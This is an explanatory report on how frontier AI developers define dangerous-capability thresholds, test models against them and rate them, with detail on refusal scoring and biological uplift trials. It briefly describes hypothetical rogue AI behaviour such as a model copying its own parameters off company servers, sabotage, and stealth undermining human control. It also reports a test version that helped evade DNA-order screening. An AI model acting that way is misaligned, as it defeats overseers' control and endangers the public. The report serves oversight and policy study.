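# How close frontier AI systems are to dangerous capability thresholds, and how that assessment has changed since 2023

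## What a dangerous capability threshold is

A dangerous capability threshold is a written description of something an AI model might be able to do, such as guiding a novice through making a known chemical weapon, and of the protections the developer should have in place once a model can do it. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) began publishing these thresholds in 2023. They test new models against them and announce a rating. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still described the company's most advanced models as not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had met the most severe of its thresholds for cyberattack.

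METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with a published policy of this kind, including Meta, Microsoft and the Korean company Naver. Three of these policies cover the leading models: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (which covers Claude), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (which covers Gemini).

### The if-then rule

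All three rest on the rule that if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place. These protections, or safeguards, include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring, limiting who gets access, and securing the model against theft.

Developers tie safeguards to a model's capabilities mostly because safeguards cost money. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that one kind of monitoring, which OpenAI made mandatory for its most capable training runs in August 2026, adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing bill. Developers don't want to pay that for a model that can barely write a working script, but they also don't want to start building the monitoring only when a model turns out to need it. A rule that requires safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability lets a developer wait to apply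 them, provided that it keeps testing. The rule also commits the company early, before it has a finished product that it badly wants to sell.

Anthropic published its policy first, in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic wanted risk governance to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable" (Anthropic, 2026), meaning that protections should grow with the danger, the text should change with experience, and other companies should be able to copy it. OpenAI's first version already had the conditional form. The company would release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or below.

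The current version of OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A High model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm by existing means, and OpenAI requires strong safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model could create an unprecedented way to cause severe harm, and OpenAI also requires safeguards during its development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be sufficient for Critical models.

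The rule had its hardest trial in August 2026, when early tests of Astra, then unreleased, led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattack. Nobody had yet shown that the model had the ability, but under the rule it was enough that nobody had shown it lacked it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the resulting safeguards, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection of the model's parameters, and monitoring whenever the model acts as an agent. The company also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls, a narrower step than halting development. The announcement does not make clear whether OpenAI considered its Critical standard already specified. The rule made the company act within a day, but it prompted judgment more than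 it triggered a fixed response. Eleven days later OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, which, Constantin reported, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

Anthropic has loosened the "then" half in a different way. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with protections that the company plans to provide whatever its rivals do, and with more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research. Crossing a threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do, a requirement in its previous policy.

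### What the three frameworks track

The frameworks overlap on five dangers. One is helping people with modest training produce known biological or chemical weapons. Another is helping skilled teams create new weapons that are worse than existing ones. Fewer people could use this kind of help, but they are better equipped. Cyberattack covers finding and exploiting software flaws, including zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. Automated AI research is dangerous indirectly because, as Anthropic reasons, it could make every other threat on the list arrive very quickly.

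Loss of human control is the least settled of the five. It concerns models that act against the wishes of the people running them, in ways those people cannot correct. Anthropic's *Pilot risk report* (2025) approaches it through sabotage, which it defines as autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. On this account, loss of control would result from sabotage, but sabotage could also lead to other disasters.

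The table paraphrases OpenAI's thresholds from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from April 2026 and Anthropic's from July 2026. "Uplift" is how much better a person does with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | High: gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with catastrophic potential | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale (also covers nuclear and radiological weapons) |
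| Novel biological and chemical weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a regulated or new biological threat without a human | CB-2: stands in for scarce world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team can go from design to deployment | No separate threshold |
| Cyberattack | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: produces working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without a human, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | No threshold in the policy | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
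| Automated AI research | High: equals a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher. Critical: improves itself through fully automated research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or AI-driven research doubles the pace of progress | Has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, or could fully automate any Google team that improves AI capabilities |
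| Loss of human control | No threshold, though OpenAI studies several related abilities | Has the access, trust and skill to make catastrophic sabotage plausible | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control |

The columns define their thresholds differently, so a rating in one cannot be directly compared with a rating in another. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe specific feats, which a tester can at least try to reproduce. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its cyber threshold by an outcome, added expected harm "at severe scale", which has to be estimated because nobody can observe it in a laboratory. The same framework has a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is "significant but not severe", which includes the entry on loss of control and another on weapons, but it does not quantify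 either "significant" or "severe". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For novel weapons, Anthropic's benchmark is an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind uses one without generative AI. All three baselines are fixed, which matters because developers that compared each new model only with last year's could pass any threshold through a long series of small steps, none of which looked large.

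A developer may take a danger seriously even where the table has a blank. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Self-replication and undermining safeguards do not yet meet these criteria, so OpenAI lists them for further research, along with nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework, leaving it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory.

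### Capability, propensity, safeguards and risk

A dangerous capability threshold describes a model's capability, which is what it can do when someone tries to get it to, or when the model itself pursues the goal. Propensity is what the model tends to do. A model can be capable of something it rarely or never does, just as a person may know how to pick locks and never burgle a house.

How much propensity matters depends on whether the harmful intent comes from people or from the model. The *Grok 4 model card* (2025), from Elon Musk's company xAI, describes two hypothetical cases. A terrorist group that wants help synthesizing a chemical weapon needs a model with advanced scientific knowledge. A rogue AI that copies its own parameters out of the company's servers needs to be good at manipulating people and hacking systems. In the first case, the humans already intend harm, so the model's inclinations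 matter only to whether it refuses to help. In the second, there is danger only if the model is inclined to act this way. Google DeepMind's rules reflect this difference by allowing a model past the stealth threshold to count as acceptable if it is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it harmful. They make no such exception for the weapons and cyber thresholds.

Safeguards restrict how a model's capabilities can be used but do not remove them. Someone who steals a model's parameters can strip out the refusal training, and anyone can do the same to an open-weight model, whose parameters are publicly available to download, modify and run. So Google DeepMind assesses a model twice, first for "inherent" risk, with no protections assumed, and then for the "residual" risk that remains with safeguards in place. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers a model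 released in autumn 2026, has separate chapters for the threshold assessments and the strength of the safeguards, and also assesses the model's alignment.

Risk is the likelihood and size of actual harm. It depends on a model's capabilities, propensities and safeguards, how many people want to do the harmful thing, and what else is available to them. The last factor is contentious. Under Google DeepMind's rules, the existence of a rival model with similar capabilities and weaker safeguards counts in favor of a release, because one more such model adds little risk. This reasoning holds for any single release, but if every developer uses it, the total risk can rise with no one responsible for it. Anthropic also allows itself arguments about how much risk a release adds, but it commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, and its board and an oversight trust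 must approve any decision in which such an argument plays a major role.

A Critical rating describes what a model is able to do, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. A model rated below the Critical threshold is not necessarily safe either, because a slightly weaker model with poor safeguards may well do more damage than a stronger model with good ones.

### What "close" can mean

When people say a model is close to a threshold, they may mean that its test scores are near a cutoff. Google DeepMind has a procedure for this. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the actual ones and examines a model more closely if it reaches an alert threshold.

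"Close" may instead refer to how soon a threshold will be crossed. Suppose two models in different fields each score ten points below a threshold. If scores in the first field rise by two points a year, the threshold is five years away. If scores in the second rise by twenty points with each release, that model's successor will cross within months. Google's alerts are partly meant to catch a model that might cross before the next full assessment, and the company says it may test more often or move the alerts if progress speeds up. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer, measured in the computing power and efficiency of training, but the company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise one.

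The third meaning, and the one most people outside the field have in mind, is how little still stands between the model and real harm. Test scores can be badly misleading about this. A model may cross a threshold by giving perfect laboratory instructions, but several obstacles remain if the user has no laboratory, materials or manual skill and the developer soon closes their account. A model can also remain below a threshold when few obstacles are left. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold for AI research is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Under that rule, the threshold could remain officially uncrossed while models did a large share of the research and faced few practical obstacles to doing the rest.

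### Who tests from outside

The developers set the thresholds and rate their own models against them, and a few outside organizations check some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and probes their safeguards. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks a model can complete on its own. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specializes in biological risks, tests what models know about handling viruses. Irregular, a private security company, tests how well models can hack.

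Developers largely decide what these bodies may see and when. Anthropic says it is working toward regular outside review of its risk reports, but its policy requires a full review only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The company's oversight trust can ask for one at other times. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because, it says, no well-established organizations or procedures for such reviews exist yet.

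## How test results become a threshold rating

Developers test a model on skills that someone would need to make a biological weapon, then infer whether it would help a novice make one, because testing that directly would involve making a weapon. The process starts with an imagined attack and ends with a decision by a company executive. At several points in between, someone has to choose a number that the evidence does not determine.

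### From a threat to a test

A threat model describes who might do harm, by what route, and what currently stops them. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its leaders, reviews and approves its threat models.

Google based its threat model for cyberattacks on past cases. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company studied at least ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous fifteen years and split each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. One or two specialists per case estimated the cost of each phase, and Google estimated how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate. There are far fewer past cases for weapons, and Google calls its estimates of harm in that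 area highly uncertain.

The developer then looks for the bottleneck, the step at which most would-be attackers fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests, ratings and safeguards, hypothesizes that one of the main bottlenecks for known biological weapons is laboratory work. Novices lack troubleshooting skill and tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. The tests are only as good as this hypothesis. If most novices fail because they cannot get the materials, a model that is excellent at troubleshooting gives them less help toward a weapon than its scores suggest.

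After identifying a bottleneck, the developer writes or borrows a proxy evaluation, a safe and measurable test that stands in for the dangerous ability. OpenAI has four for the High biology threshold, all about fixing or understanding laboratory work. Its proxies for the Critical threshold, which concerns new weapons, are less direct. One asks the model to predict how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect what the protein does. The protein is harmless, but OpenAI reasons that a model that does badly at this narrow task probably can't design a new pathogen, which is harder.

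Tests like these run automatically, so a developer can repeat them for every release. OpenAI also uses slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, probing by human experts and assessments by outside groups. Astra's cyber rating drew on deep dives in which the company's security experts watched the model attack real software but were not allowed to give it ideas.

### Where the passing mark comes from

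OpenAI sets indicative thresholds for its automated tests. These are scores, chosen in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. A model that passes an indicative threshold is not automatically rated as having reached the capability threshold.

For three of the four High biology tests, OpenAI sets the mark at about the 80th percentile of experts, a score that beats roughly four specialists in five. On a set of 322 virology questions, the mark is only 31 per cent, because the questions were so hard that the 36 virologists who tried them averaged 22.1 per cent. The mark is 54 per cent on a test of published laboratory protocols, based on the scores of 19 scientists, and 36.4 per cent on a test built from unpublished protocols, based on the scores of 12. In a group of 12, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so one person's unusually high or low score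 could move the mark.

The fourth test, on tacit knowledge, has a mark of 80 per cent. OpenAI calculated this by taking the answer experts most often gave to each question and scoring those answers as if one person had written them. Pooling answers tends to cancel out individual mistakes, so the mark is probably harder to reach than a typical expert's score.

Comparing models with experts makes some sense even though the High threshold is about novices, because a novice using a model that troubleshoots like a specialist has something like a specialist on call. But an exam doesn't measure how well the model can coach a novice who describes the problem badly, or whether the novice can carry out the advice.

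OpenAI had no comparable group of human test-takers to set a mark for the Critical biology tests. Astra's system card introduced three tests, and OpenAI based their marks on internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts, adding a statistical baseline for one test. OpenAI calls the approach preliminary and says of each test that setting the threshold "is difficult". The experts had to judge what score on a harmless task would indicate a dangerous ability that nobody has yet seen in a model. OpenAI published the marks alongside the first scores, so readers cannot confirm that it chose the marks first, as its framework requires.

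### How sixteen refusals decided a result

Before scoring a model, testers have to draw out its full ability, which is called elicitation. They give it the best settings, suitable tools, plenty of computing power and sometimes extra training. OpenAI aims to match the upper end of what a determined attacker would manage. Google DeepMind wants its tests to be conservative because it expects that outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to elicit dangerous abilities. The exception is AI research, where it doubts that anyone will try much harder than Google itself. In that area, it may also judge a model by how much it speeds up the company's own work.

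Refusals interfere with elicitation because a model trained to decline dangerous questions also declines them in tests. Its score then reflects its safety training as well as its knowledge. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, often called a helpful-only model. OpenAI used such a version in its Critical biology tests of Astra. For the High tests, it reported both the ordinary score and an adjusted score that counts every refusal as correct.

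That adjustment raised Astra's score on the tacit knowledge test from 63.33 per cent to 90.00 per cent, taking it past the 80 per cent mark. The test has 60 questions, each with four possible answers. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and never published them. If OpenAI scored each question once, Astra got 38 right and 6 wrong and refused 16, where refusals include cautious replies that did not fully answer the question. SecureBio uses a third method on its own tests, leaving out refused questions.

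| How refusals count | Correct answers | Score | Against the 80% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| As wrong | 38 of 60 | 63% | Below |
| As right | 54 of 60 | 90% | Above |
| Left out | 38 of 44 | 86% | Above |

The pass mark works out to 48 correct answers, so Astra needed correct answers to 10 of the 16 questions it refused. Blind guessing would have produced about 4, for a final score of 70 per cent. If Astra were as accurate on the refused questions as on the rest, it would have gotten about 14 right and passed easily. The test cannot be used to distinguish these cases, because it provides no evidence of whether Astra could have answered the questions it refused.

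If evaluators count refusals as wrong answers, they may miss a dangerous ability, because an attacker who gets around the refusals gets the knowledge behind them. Counting refusals as correct avoids this but may credit the model with knowledge it lacks, and a model that refused all 60 questions would score 100 per cent. This overestimate grows as refusal training improves. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the High tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

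Leaving refusals out of the score assumes that the refused questions were no harder than the others. That may not hold, because refusal training targets the most hazardous material, which may also be the most obscure. Two models that refuse different questions are also scored on different sets of questions.

OpenAI's adjustment is the cautious choice, and the company calls the result an upper bound. Giving the 60 questions to a helpful-only model would produce better evidence than any correction, though still imperfect. On the human protein test, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and ordinary Astra scored 0.40, so removing refusals does not always raise a score. OpenAI used the higher score.

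Astra passed three of the four High tests with the adjustment and would have passed two without it. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how many tests a model must pass to be rated High. The company also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are saturated, meaning that models score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI rated Astra High as a precaution and said that laboratory studies might eventually lead it to change the rating.

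### Ruling an ability in and ruling it out

A tester can show that a model has an ability by getting it to use that ability. If the model fails the test, the tester can rule the ability out only by arguing that nobody else would succeed with better prompts, more computing power or further training.

Google uses multiple-choice tests of weapons knowledge as a proxy evaluation, and points out that this knowledge is necessary for causing harm but not sufficient. A low score is therefore some evidence that a model can't help an attacker much, which makes the tests useful for clearing weak models. Once a model scores well, the developer can't use the tests to rule the ability out or to show that it exists.

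Developers often respond with a precautionary rating, applying the safeguards for a threshold without having established that the model crossed it. Some of these ratings are later revised. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons, and Anthropic released the model with the stricter protections it had prepared for that case. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its weapons threshold, but decided after more analysis that it had not. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met the Critical level for cyberattack, and by the model's release on September 3, the company believed that it did.

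Astra's two ratings at release therefore mean different things. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattack because it believes the model has the relevant ability, and High for biology because it has not been able to rule that out.

A "not crossed" rating can also cover very different levels of confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview concluded that the model was below the company's threshold for automated AI research, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, largely because of the model's hacking ability, although the company's scaling policy has no cyber threshold and did not require the restriction.

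A developer that already has High safeguards from its last model can reuse most of them, so it loses little by rating the next model High as a precaution. A Critical rating could mean halting development, so OpenAI has a much stronger reason to want that level of capability ruled out.

### Alerts below the threshold

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattack. Google investigated and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold itself.

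Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, also reached the cyber alert. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google's benchmark but solved none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. Google again found that the model was below the threshold and kept its safeguards in place. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same result, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record of Google's disclosure. By then several models in a row had reached the alert, so it still gave Google a reason to keep its safeguards but no longer showed whether a new model was closer to the threshold than the last.

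After an alert, Google DeepMind prepares a response, usually involving more safeguards. If it finds the risk acceptable and the threshold still distant, the response may include changing the alert. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets the company change an alert that its own model triggered.

### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that a threshold has been crossed, find that it hasn't, or ask for a more in-depth assessment. It sends its recommendations to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision. OpenAI leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation. A board committee oversees this process, and the board can reverse a decision.

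The people who decide whether a model is dangerous also answer for the company's revenue. A higher rating can raise computing costs, delay the launch and limit how many customers get full access. This commercial pressure does not always determine the rating, since OpenAI gave its flagship model the most severe cyber rating on its scale. But OpenAI still launched the model, and the pressure shifted to the decision about whether the safeguards were good enough, which the company's leadership also made.

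Some critics thought OpenAI had been slow to use the Critical rating. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), published in late July, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that a model in use inside OpenAI appeared to meet the Critical definition for cyberattack. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, agreed, based on what he called "a plain reading" of the text. OpenAI announced its August decision about Astra less than two weeks later. Calvin and Johnson had only public information, not the company's test results, so their reading doesn't prove that OpenAI delayed. Still, the definition was clear enough for outsiders to apply it and reach a different answer from the company's public position.

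Competition could also weaken the safeguards that a rating requires. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguard requirements, though not the rating itself, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm what the rival did, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met most of these conditions.

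Outside testers are the main check on this process, and they can catch real mistakes. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes how SecureBio received several versions of OpenAI's next flagship model, including one with no biological safeguards. An early version with one layer of protection switched off rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous DNA orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused all of these requests. The versions with full protections had refused them throughout. SecureBio had the model for four days before it delivered preliminary findings and for 18 days before its final report. OpenAI released the model four days after the final report.

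Other testers have had more limited access. The UK AI Security Institute wanted to assess how well people could monitor Astra's reasoning but could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI reported that up to 80 per cent of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing in the institute's long cyber simulations. Google's outside testers examined an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google judged close enough to the final one.

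Outside testers can check a score or find a missing safeguard, but they don't decide the rating. OpenAI's framework promises independent capability testing only when the company thinks a release warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible". The findings are one part of the evidence. For example, the outside tester Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target. OpenAI, whose own experts had seen the model break into a hardened operating system, took the more severe view and rated Astra Critical.

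Developers reply that judgment is unavoidable. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is young. A fixed rule would also have problems. If passing three of four tests automatically meant a High rating, two tests that may be saturated would have decided Astra's biology rating. OpenAI says it treats all its scores as lower bounds because better elicitation could always reveal more capability.

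There are strong reasons to use judgment in rating a model, but they don't justify leaving that judgment to the company selling it. If test scores are lower bounds on capability, a developer should be more hesitant to declare a model below a threshold, especially when the passing marks are provisional. Publishing the raw scores, the adjustments and the passing marks at least lets outsiders redo the reasoning, as with the 16 refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) makes this a little easier by separating the tests that informed each rating from those included only for information.

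## Help with making known biological and chemical weapons

In January 2024, two trials found that AI models gave little or no measurable help to people planning a biological attack. By September 2026, OpenAI had rated its flagship model High in this area, and Anthropic was applying the safeguards for CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, to its most capable models. Models improved greatly in between, but neither company has shown that a novice with a model can make a weapon. Instead, the tests both companies had used to show that models fell short stopped giving that result.

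Most of the evidence concerns biology, so combined ratings for biological and chemical weapons have much less support on the chemical side. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and also uses the results to set its rating for chemical weapons. Anthropic had two specialists in chemical weapons defense probe Claude Mythos Preview, and reported that their impressions matched those of the biologists.

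### The trials of 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an exercise in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had small teams plan a biological attack. Some teams used only the internet, while others also used a language model. Each team had up to seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, lists 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64 for the difference in results. If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. RAND concluded that the models available at the time had not measurably changed the risk of an attack.

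OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a trial with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half students who had taken at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours to complete five written tasks, one for each stage of making and releasing a weapon. Specialists marked the answers out of ten without knowing which came from GPT-4 users. The average accuracy score was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

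OpenAI called GPT-4's effect "at most a mild uplift" and warned that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects, so GPT-4 may have given moderate help that the trial missed. The experts gained more than the students, possibly because only they had a version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. OpenAI also found that the relevant literature was easier to find online than it had expected, so a model can add less when someone is only gathering information.

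Anthropic ran a trial in 2024 with 30 experts and its Claude 3 model, and also found no significant uplift. All three trials measured only what people could write down, not whether they could carry out the work.

### How the ratings changed in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections that it had not applied to any earlier model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures to make the model harder to misuse and its parameters harder to steal. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons, and it later specified that it meant people with basic scientific training.

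One test behind the decision was a trial, described in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025), plans from participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those from the internet-only group. That ratio is hard to interpret because one or two unusually good plans can change it substantially in groups this small, and a plan that scores two and a half times as high as a poor one may still fail.

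OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI rated it High while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test scores alone would probably not have justified this rating. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology questions, and it fell short of OpenAI's expert marks for fixing laboratory protocols and for tacit knowledge. But OpenAI thought its earlier models were already very close to the High threshold, and reasoned that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to cross it.

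OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They rated its answers to knowledge and troubleshooting questions about equal to a subject-matter expert's. They thought it would most help people who already had laboratory experience and judgment, such as graduate students. The system still made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months and cost them thousands of dollars. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating in nearly the same words.

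Google DeepMind also had doubts that year, but still classed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as below its weapons threshold. There is less public evidence about Chinese models. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers, including Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. It credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

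The American developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared how much Beam and China's Kimi K3 helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. Reflection found no statistically significant difference and concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because two equally dangerous models would also show no difference. It was designed to test whether releasing Beam would add to the risk Kimi K3 already posed. It also had few participants, one of whom was a significant outlier, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

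### Virology questions and other exams

The 322 virology questions among OpenAI's High tests are SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic also uses. Virologists wrote the questions, which cover problems that come up in laboratory work, and reviewed one another's. Each question describes a situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements. The test-taker earns credit only by picking every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, because there are 16 ways to mark four statements true or false and 1,024 ways to mark ten.

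Expert virologists averaged only 22.1 per cent, partly because the marking is strict. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3 per cent, followed by Mythos Preview with 57.4 per cent in April 2026 and Astra with 55.78 per cent in September 2026. These scores can't be compared with ChatGPT agent's, because OpenAI used a different virology test in 2025, with 350 questions and an average human score of 40 per cent.

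Astra's results on all four of OpenAI's tests for the High threshold were:

| Test | What it asks for | OpenAI's mark | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Picking all the true statements about a virology problem | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA | Written fixes for errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice answers that normally take hands-on experience | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
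| TroubleshootingBench | Written fixes for errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra scored below the line only on ProtocolQA. Each question takes a common published protocol, introduces a serious error and describes the failed result, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. In 2025, OpenAI reported a median score of 42 per cent among the scientists who took the test, so Astra performs about as well as a typical scientist with a doctorate, whereas it beat the virologists by a wide margin. Having to write an answer instead of choosing one may make the test harder, but this can't fully explain the result, since TroubleshootingBench also requires written answers and Astra scored above the line there.

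On the tacit knowledge test, Astra matches the 80th percentile of individual experts with doctorates, even if every refusal counts as wrong. OpenAI put that percentile at 63 per cent in 2025, so Astra's result is stronger than a comparison with the pooled 80 per cent mark suggests.

SecureBio tested Astra separately. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 57.8 per cent on the virology test and 57.7 per cent on a newer version of it, the highest scores SecureBio had seen on either. On questions about dangerous human pathogens, it scored 65.9 per cent, about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 66.5 per cent. On World-Class Biology, a test of rare expertise, Astra scored 61.6 per cent and Sol 67.6 per cent. Some of these differences may be due to refusals, because SecureBio excludes refused questions from the scores. Overall, the results don't show a general improvement in biological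 knowledge from Sol to Astra.

SecureBio also tested whether models could evade the screening of DNA orders. A version of Astra that did not refuse requests scored 0.728, barely above Sol's 0.726, but it produced the first answer to receive full credit from SecureBio. Reviewers questioned that answer's efficiency and reliability, and were unsure whether it would work in practice.

### What people can write with a model's help

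*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested whether novices could use a model's knowledge to complete computer-based biology tasks. Novices answered about 5 per cent of questions correctly without a model and over 17 per cent with one. After statistical adjustment, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with a model (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without a model and 27.7 per cent with one, several points above the virologists' average.

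In 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons background 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures would be a notable result. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and none produced a complete protocol. They still did significantly better than the six biologists who had only the internet.

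These averages are noisy. Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, worse than the 5.6 of an earlier group with the older Opus 4.5 and an extra day to finish. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 in five attempts on its own, so adding a trained biologist made no visible difference to the written protocol.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate Mythos Preview's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific, usable information and saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, equivalent to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. The experts complained that it favored over-complicated methods, stated speculation as confidently as established fact, and failed to challenge their mistaken assumptions. A novice would be less able to spot these problems.

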